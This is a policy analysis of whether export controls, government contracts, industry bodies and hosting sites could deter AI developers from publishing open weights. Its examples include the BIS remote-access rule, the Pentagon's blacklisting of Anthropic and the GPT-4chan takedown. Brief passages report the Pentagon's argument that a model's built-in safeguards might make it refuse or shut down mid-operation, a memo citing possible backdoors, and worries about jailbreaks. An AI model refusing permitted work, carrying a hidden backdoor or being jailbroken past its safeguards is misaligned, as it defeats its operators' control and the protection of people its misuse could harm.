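"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s or a few hundred of the newest chips.

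That is enough to train a respectable model, though slowly. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as the H100. With 760 such chips, the same training would take about five months. Kimi K3 has four times as many weights as V3 and almost certainly needed much more computing power, so a laboratory could not stay under the threshold and keep up with the most advanced models.

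It could try renting slightly less computing power than the threshold at each of several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule treats data centres as one if they are networked to work as a unified whole. Separate sites might avoid being counted together, but they are poorly suited to a large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange results. They would be more useful for answering users' requests, which different machines can handle independently. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important topics in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

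The laboratory that rents the chips does not have to get the licence. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because a data centre in Malaysia needs American chips and a court or regulator may be able to reach its owners. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. An operator cannot protect itself by failing to ask, because "knowledge" under US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable.

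According to Compute Law Blog, a violation can bring a civil penalty of up to 374,474 dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violators can go to prison. Operators may worry more about losing their supply of chips. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies and has no licence by 17 February 2027 will "face future export restrictions". BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further chip controls.

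The rule leaves some room for business with China. BIS will review applications for these data centres case by case, whereas listed companies face a presumption of denial. It has also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media.

### The listing of Megaspeed

Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department filed Entity List additions for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based chip buyer, and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Bot Mutiny, citing news reports, describes Apex as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal avenue to protect its rights. The stated reason for the listings was a risk of diversion, not Alibaba's practice of publishing model weights.

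Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, about 17 months before the government listed the company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that the two companies had by then made deals worth 12 billion dollars. The Justice Department has taken over a criminal investigation, but no charges have been reported.

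For other data centre operators, the listing and the rule together work fairly well as a conditional sanction. An operator knows which conduct is forbidden, has a date by which to stop or apply for a licence, and has just seen a competitor lose access to American goods. If it turns Chinese customers away, it can generally keep buying chips.

Operators seem to have believed the threat. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) relays a Bloomberg interview with Ronit Jain, the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power. Jain said that data centres in the region were trying to sell spare capacity meant for Chinese customers in the US. Malaysia has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule. Liquid Compute's index shows the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip falling by 7 per cent, from 7.72 dollars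 at the end of October to 7.19 dollars on 24 November. One firm's index over a few weeks is weak evidence, and the price was still far above the 4.55 dollars of a year earlier, but one would expect such a fall if a large group of customers had suddenly become hard to serve.

### The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

The Business Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 26 November that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely. No such cutoff had happened. Moonshot may also have reasons to overstate the delay, such as persuading officials that the rule is working well enough without further measures, or to understate it for its investors. It is not possible to tell from the report whether the estimate is too high or too low.

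If the forecast is right and the interval between Kimi models doubles from six months to a year, Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier would grow by three months. This assumes that the frontier advances steadily and that each new model starts out equally far behind it. The lag then grows until the next model appears, so on average it exceeds the lag at release by half the interval, which is three months with a six-month interval and six months with a yearly one. The increase would be larger if the shortage also made each new model weaker, and smaller for users of open models in general, who can switch to whichever developer has published most recently. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, put the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

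The delay at Z.ai is harder to attribute to the rule. The rule had been in force for only a week when the delay of GLM-5.5 became public, and one of the newspaper's sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the source thought the computing restrictions could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule may therefore explain any further delay into 2027, but it hardly explains the earlier one.

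Z.ai still released the smaller GLM-5.4 that week, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Even if the company is overstating this, the release shows how a laboratory can respond to scarce computing power by improving a smaller model.

### Why the rule gives no reason to withhold weights

Under the November rule, a laboratory loses the same access to overseas chips whether or not it publishes. In the terms used earlier, *S* may be enormous, but *p*, the extra chance of suffering it because of publication, is about zero. The rule is therefore a clear case of incapacitation. If GLM-5.5 is released in the spring with open weights, the rule will have worked as designed, because its stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models.

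The rule may even encourage developers to publish weights. It covers running models as well as training them, so Moonshot will find it harder to rent chips in Singapore to serve its customers. But whether the rule applies depends on the nationality of the company receiving the computing power, not the model's origin. A Singaporean or American company can download Kimi K3 and run it on the same chips. Publishing weights has therefore become a way for Chinese developers to reach foreign users without renting chips abroad.

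The same rule also repealed the only US control that dealt with model weights directly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models. The Trump administration never enforced it. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the control as applying to closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not cover developers that published their weights, so even if enforced, it would have given them no reason to keep a model private.

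The Bureau of Industry and Security's abandoned *AI Diffusion Rule* contained one idea that could be useful here. It warned cloud companies that they might have aided a violation if they helped certain foreign customers train a model with controlled weights and the weights were then exported without a required licence. This would have made the supplier of computing power answer for what happened to the weights afterward.

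### Making access depend on the release

BIS could turn the November rule into a deterrent by attaching a condition about publication to the licences it grants. For example, it might allow a data centre in Malaysia to serve Moonshot for two years, with the licence lapsing if Moonshot publishes the weights of a model above a stated level of capability. Case-by-case review allows officials to set such terms. They already attach detailed conditions to some sales of less advanced Nvidia chips to China, requiring exporters to name the intended remote users and verify limits on the transfer of model weights.

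An invented example shows how much would depend on whether the licence is a real offer. Suppose publishing is worth $400 million more to a laboratory than its best alternative, and overseas computing power is worth $1 billion. The laboratory would lose that computing power within about three months, so *d* is about 0.95.

- If the laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of losing access when it publishes and a 10 per cent chance when it doesn't, *p* is 0.8 and the expected penalty is 760 million dollars. It should hold back.
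- If it suspects that officials will cut it off anyway, and puts the chance at 50 per cent even if it doesn't publish, *p* falls to 0.4 and the penalty to 380 million. It should publish.

The second case seems closer to how Chinese companies would see such an offer today. BIS justified the rule by the danger that advanced models will help foreign militaries and intelligence services, and a laboratory that withholds its weights poses the same danger. American officials would have to reward a Chinese company for keeping its powerful models private by letting it train them on American chips, which many of the rule's supporters would find absurd.

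The condition should apply to anything the customer publishes, since nobody outside the laboratory can easily prove which chips trained which model. It should also cover affiliates, or the laboratory could hand its weights to a sister company for release. The data centre holds the licence, so it would lose its permission over an act it cannot control. It would presumably insist on a contract that makes the laboratory pay for this, which might be useful because the laboratory would then lose money as well as access.

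The penalty would always come after training was finished. A laboratory that has downloaded its weights no longer needs the chips it trained them on, so losing those chips would affect only its next model and its hosted service. If its lease was about to end anyway or it had found other chips, the threat would be weak when the laboratory was deciding whether to release the weights.

### What cloud companies could do themselves

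A cloud company can drop a customer without a new law. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division suspended Parler, a social network, because it thought Parler was failing to remove violent posts, and the site was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Both companies imposed these penalties quickly, while Commerce needed years in the Megaspeed case.

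Parler returned with another host, and The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon. Renting thousands of AI chips at short notice is much harder than moving a website, but a provider with spare capacity will be tempted to accept a customer that a competitor has rejected. One company's terms of service would therefore have little effect unless most of the large providers adopted the same ones. No provider is publicly known to have dropped an AI developer for publishing weights, and providers have a reason not to, since they earn money from customers who run open models.

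The rule requires a data centre to find out who owns its customer, but not what the customer will do with a model. To identify a planned release, a provider would also have to ask what the customer is training and whether it intends to publish the model. The provider could see from its own records that somebody was using a great many chips for months, but not what would happen to the weights.

Nvidia is introducing its own requirement that cloud companies outside the US verify where their chips are, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article, citing the research centre CSET, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Nvidia has not given a starting date. Verification could show that a rack has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not who is using it over the internet or whether they plan to publish a model.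 The requirement does show that a dominant supplier can impose terms on the whole industry without waiting for a government, and a condition on model releases would need such a supplier.

### Other chips, and what is left to threaten

The rule does nothing about weights that are already public. Running a published model takes far less computing power than training it, and adapting it to a new purpose usually does too. People can do both on chips anywhere, including the Alibaba and Huawei hardware that was ready for K3 when Moonshot published it.

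Smuggled chips can replace some of what the laboratories used to rent. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips turned up in Shanghai in November, and Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that the rack's maker had shipped it to Malaysia under licence a year earlier. Nobody has confirmed how it got to China. Each rack holds only 72 chips, so a laboratory would need a great many racks. Smuggling is also expensive. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to 3.4 million dollars on the grey market in Shenzhen. These servers normally contain eight chips, which would cost about half a million dollars a year to rent at the November price, so a buyer who pays 3.4 million dollars is paying nearly seven years' rent up front.

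Chinese chips are the more important substitute. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C is roughly four fifths as fast as an H100, so if Huawei met this target, its output would equal about 475,000 H100s. That is over 600 times the threshold in the November rule, though every large technology company in China would be competing for the chips.

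Chinese chips have had problems beyond their rated speed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and run into persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The threat of losing American chips is powerful as long as Chinese laboratories need them for training, which is harder to move to Chinese chips than running a model is. But Meituan's claim to have trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips suggests that this dependence is weakening. Each laboratory that switches has less to lose from any future American threat, and the November rule gives all of them a strong reason to switch.

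The US's remaining leverage will depend on how BIS handles the first licence applications. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to apply, and Moonshot's forecast implies that it still had overseas access in late November. BIS can threaten to take overseas computing power away from laboratories that publish weights only if it approves some of the applications. If it refuses them all, it could still threaten to block direct sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which the government has reviewed case by case since January 2026. However, Introl notes that those sales already come with a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on volume.

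## What losing government work cost Anthropic

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so a developer that displeases one can lose a customer. No public record shows a government cancelling a developer's contracts for publishing weights. In the closest case, the US Defense Department cut off Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2026 over a different matter. The Department told Anthropic in advance what it wanted, by when, and what would happen if Anthropic did not comply, whereas officials never clearly threatened Moonshot over publishing Kimi K3.

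### The ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

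On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of work with the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency. He also mentioned the alternative of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

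Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

Congress had created this kind of designation to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) pointed out that no American company had publicly received one before. The Department gave its reasons in a four-page memo, written after both announcements, which cites possible backdoors in Claude and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, the government conceded that Claude itself was no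 riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second statute. It upheld that designation 2–1 in September.

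| Measure | Whom it affected | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The President's order | All federal agencies | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | Every company that supplies the military | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the first statute | Suppliers of the military's national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the second statute | The Department and contractors working for it | The appeals court upheld it |

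The appeals court majority in Washington accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

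The evidence before Judge Lin weighs against the fear of a sudden shutdown. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic's two restrictions exist only in a contract, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. In these respects the military's copy of Claude is much like a downloaded open-weight model. The judges in Washington had a stronger point about the model's built-in safeguards, since a model can refuse a request without its maker doing anything.

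### Small contract, frightened customers

The agreement was worth at most 100 million dollars a year, about half of one per cent of Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was running at over 19 billion dollars a year in the week of the designation, according to BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained" and cited evidence that Anthropic had gained from refusing, including second place for its app in the App Store. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation would not affect the vast majority of them. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at over 65 billion dollars a year, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

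Anthropic told Judge Lin that, by its estimate, the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about being associated with the company. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were pausing projects because of the label.

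Anthropic had a motive for each account, since it wanted to calm its customers but also had to show the judge serious harm. The accounts can both be true because they refer to different government measures. Amodei was describing the Department's formal letter, which applies only to work on the Department's contracts. The estimate of billions assumed that Hegseth's ban on all dealings and the President's order would also stand. Many large companies sell to the US military, and Hegseth's ban would have made each of them choose between the Pentagon and Claude.

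Anthropic's growth since then is weak evidence of what the full version would have cost, because that version lasted only 27 days before Judge Lin suspended it. Lin made the same point when the government cited the company's rising valuation.

A developer weighing a release would need to know which version to expect. In the earlier invented example, publishing is worth 400 million dollars more than the best alternative, so losing a 200 million dollar contract would not deter the developer even if the loss were certain. If frightened customers would cost it another 2 billion, a chance of about one in five of losing both would be enough to deter it, leaving aside delay and reputation. Lost revenue overstates the damage, though, because a company that is short of computing power can sell the freed capacity to someone else. A developer with good lawyers would also expect a court to block the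 broadest measures fairly quickly, as Judge Lin did.

### Why Anthropic did not give way

Anthropic said on 27 February that no punishment would change its position. It still had both restrictions in place in May, according to Axios, and was still fighting the designation in October. The most obvious reason is that it cared deeply about the restrictions. It told Judge Lin that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" of the company. In this it resembles the groups that publish weights out of conviction.

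Refusing also improved Anthropic's reputation with part of the public. In a message to employees that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the public and the media saw the company as heroes. In the terms used earlier, *L* was negative, at least with consumers, which offset some of the loss from worried businesses. If the US government punished a developer for publishing weights, the developer could probably expect similar sympathy, particularly abroad.

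It is also doubtful that accepting the government's terms would have protected Anthropic. Judge Lin read one of the government's filings as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures simply by doing so on 27 February. The filing came too late to influence Anthropic's decision, but it is relevant to any company that later receives an ultimatum.

The government found it hard to do without Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written the memo against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. According to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it.

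The government could more easily cancel an open-weight developer's contracts, since agencies could keep running its model afterward. That makes a threat to cancel more believable. But the developer may have little government revenue to lose, because agencies can use the published model without paying for it.

### The order that switched off two Claude models

In June 2026 another department, Commerce, stopped two of Anthropic's hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, within hours. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to them. This applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in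 *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the department was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

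The ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. By 30 June the Commerce Department had authorized release to certain trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown, and on 1 July Graylin and Rosenwasser described the ban as reversed.

The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce has long sent private letters telling exporters that they need a licence to deal with a particular party, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether laws on transferring technology can govern who uses a model. Anthropic thought there had been a misunderstanding, but it switched the models off before arguing its case.

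The letter worked because Anthropic was able to obey it. If the company had published Fable 5's weights on 11 June, the same letter could have stopped it from distributing more copies. Similar letters might have reached American hosting companies, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would have kept it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints.

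The episode also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights, because they had seen the US government take away a hosted model overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run anywhere. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the order. That is plausible for the marketing but can hardly be true of the models themselves, since nobody trains and tests a large model in a day. If a model attracts more attention from customers because no government can switch it off, *G*, the developer's gain from publishing, goes up.

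### Official support for open weights

The US government has also encouraged openness directly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the government should create a supportive environment for open models but leave each developer to decide whether to release one. It argued that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and that the United States should want those standards to be American. The main help it promised was better access to computing power for start-ups and researchers.

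Meta has had more specific encouragement. In November 2024 it exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, approved Llama for use across agencies. Meta charges nothing for Llama, so it mostly gains goodwill and an official endorsement to show other customers.

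Developers know that this support makes the government less likely to punish an American developer for an ordinary release. They could lose the support if they published a model that officials think is dangerous, but losing it would do them little harm. If the government stopped recommending Llama, Meta would lose no income, and agencies that already had the weights could keep using them.

Some of the support for open models comes from worry about China. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would let Chinese models spread instead. This is a reasonable argument about influence, but it does not address the possibility that a particular model could do serious harm whoever made it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations also signed a letter against broad restrictions on open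 models, according to Lawfare.

### Who has government work to lose

The Chinese developers that publish the strongest open models have no significant US government contracts, so the US cannot penalize them by withdrawing government work. The Chinese government could stop doing business with them, but the US does not control that decision.

Several American developers have large government contracts to lose. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to 200 million dollars each. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also share military cloud contracts worth up to 9 billion dollars, far more than any of them is likely to earn from publishing a model. If the government made those contracts depend on restraint in releasing model weights, the threat of losing them would be serious.

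The US government has so far shown no sign of wanting to withhold work from companies that release model weights. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and the next day the General Services Administration announced that each federal agency could use ChatGPT for a year for $1. Google and xAI have also published weights without any reported loss of government business. The released models were weaker than the companies' best hosted models, so we can't infer from these cases how officials would react to a release they considered dangerous.

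The Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic counts in favour of open weights. The Pentagon wanted a model that was free of its maker's restrictions and that a supplier could not disable during an operation, and open weights offer both. A military customer might therefore be the part of the government least likely to object to publication, unless it feared what an enemy could do with the same model.

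It might have grounds for that fear. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group, complains that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A future defence secretary could argue that publishing the weights of a model the military relies on lets an adversary search it for inputs that make it fail. The argument would be much weaker against a company that sold the military one model and published the weights of another.

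## Expulsion from industry bodies, removal from hosting sites and reputation

An industry body can expel a developer, a hosting site can take down its model, and researchers and customers can think less of the developer. These penalties don't require a statute and can take effect within days. But so far they have done developers little harm, and publishing weights often improves a developer's reputation.

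### The Frontier Model Forum

The obvious industry body to expel a developer from is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum had announced no other new members by February 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three conditions for members. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record on safety, including published guidelines for managing risks and evidence that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. The conditions do not mention open weights or how a member could be expelled. The Forum's bylaws may cover expulsion, but there is no public record of the Forum expelling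 a member.

A company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would mainly lose access to information from other members. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged information including collections of jailbreaks. They also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to distil their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Such information mainly helps protect hosted models, so a company that publishes most of its models would miss it less.

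An expelled member's other losses would be small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the Forum's yearly revenue at $3 million. This money comes from members' fees, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page, so an expelled member would save an average of about half a million dollars a year. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, but the grants go to outside researchers. It plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members, so an expelled company might regain some of the access it had lost.

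The remaining members would also lose the expelled company's warnings about flaws it found. Representatives of the six companies make up the Forum's board, and five of the six (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have published weights themselves. On 15 October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, to users whose requests it approves, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026). If the board expelled a company merely for publishing weights, it would be condemning its own members' practice. It might act against a particularly reckless release, but nobody knows how reckless the release would have to be, so a developer has little reason to expect a penalty.

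Most of the leading open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral and Nvidia, cannot be expelled from the Frontier Model Forum because they never joined. Their models are good enough to qualify. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, and the best open-weight models are only three or four months behind the leaders. It is hard to imagine the Forum offering Z.ai membership in return for restraint, though it could in theory, because its members are using it to catch Chinese companies copying their models.

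### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has tried self-regulation for much longer. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. A major reason was the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to follow. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions, and companies assessed their own progress.

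The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled no one during the code's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish each other.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked without penalties. They used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every facility by how far it was above or below that level. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

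Members did not improve faster than non-members. They had started out dirtier than comparable firms, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, although that comparison relies entirely on firms that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership brought no detectable improvement than that it made companies worse. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members, and King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it.

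From 2005, the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

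King became more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he wrote that changes to the programme seemed to have helped, and that participants were now more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. The two later studies are better evidence about certification itself because they compare members with non-members before and after the 2005 change. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017, but it gives no figure for non-members, so it doesn't show whether the programme made a difference.

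Auditors would probably do even less to deter open-weight releases, because anyone can already see when a company has published its weights. The chemical auditors also certified companies for having a system to manage pollution, not for polluting little. Auditors of an AI developer might similarly confirm that it has a committee for approving releases without examining what the committee approves.

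King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which had a much better reputation. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Its members knew that it could leave punishment to the regulator.

### New bodies without a regulator behind them

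Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

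The new body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled broker loses its business. Nobody has yet set out what the AI body could do to a member that broke its rules, and no law would require a developer to join. The body could still gain some power if large customers or insurers refused to deal with developers it had not approved. That would hurt a company selling hosted models to banks far more than a laboratory that gives its weights away.

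Other promises that companies made in autumn 2026 are weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, but it is only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement. It is unclear how a shutdown mechanism would apply to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

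### Removal from hosting sites

A hosting site can act against a model without consulting the rest of the industry. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He had made it by training an existing open model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He uploaded the weights to Hugging Face and used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board, where users did not know they were talking to a machine.

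Hugging Face at first kept the model and only disabled the feature for trying it in a browser. It blocked downloads within days as criticism grew. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies stayed available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive.

The affair did Kilcher little harm. Several hundred people, many of them AI researchers, signed a letter of condemnation organized by Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich. The signatories objected mainly to the bots and accepted that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text. Kilcher kept his audience, and in April 2023 OpenAssistant, a chatbot project he helped to lead, published its own models on Hugging Face, which had restricted his earlier model but had not banned him.

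Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it because its researchers had missed a toxicity test. The researchers apologized and said they would release the model again after testing, but Microsoft never did. Users could easily do without the official version because other people put the largest model back online. Its Apache 2.0 licence permitted this, since it irrevocably allows anyone to copy and share the work.

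Microsoft was somewhat embarrassed and lost control over where people got the model, but there is no sign that it lost customers or contracts. The team's leader announced in May 2025 that they had moved to the Chinese company Tencent, though there is no good evidence that the deletion was the reason. The episode may well have made other Microsoft teams more careful about completing their tests. That would be useful, but it affects how a company prepares a release rather than whether it publishes weights.

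A larger removal followed in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to imitate real people. It acted under pressure from the payment companies it needed to charge its users. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them.

Hugging Face could hurt a large developer more than it hurt Kilcher, because many users look there first for new models. But its business depends on open models, and a developer can release models without it. Mistral published its first model in September 2023 by posting a torrent link on social media, and Alibaba runs its own large model library, ModelScope. Unless a law binds all hosts, a well-known developer banned by one of them loses some convenience and visibility, so *S* is very small.

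### Reputation as a cost and a gain

Publishing weights makes a developer popular with many of the people it most wants to impress. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that researchers like to work on open systems that others will adopt, and that this helps Meta recruit. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry when it published R1 in January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. R1 was also very good and very cheap, so openness explains only part of the app's success. But the open weights let outsiders check how good R1 was, which made the company's claims easier to believe.

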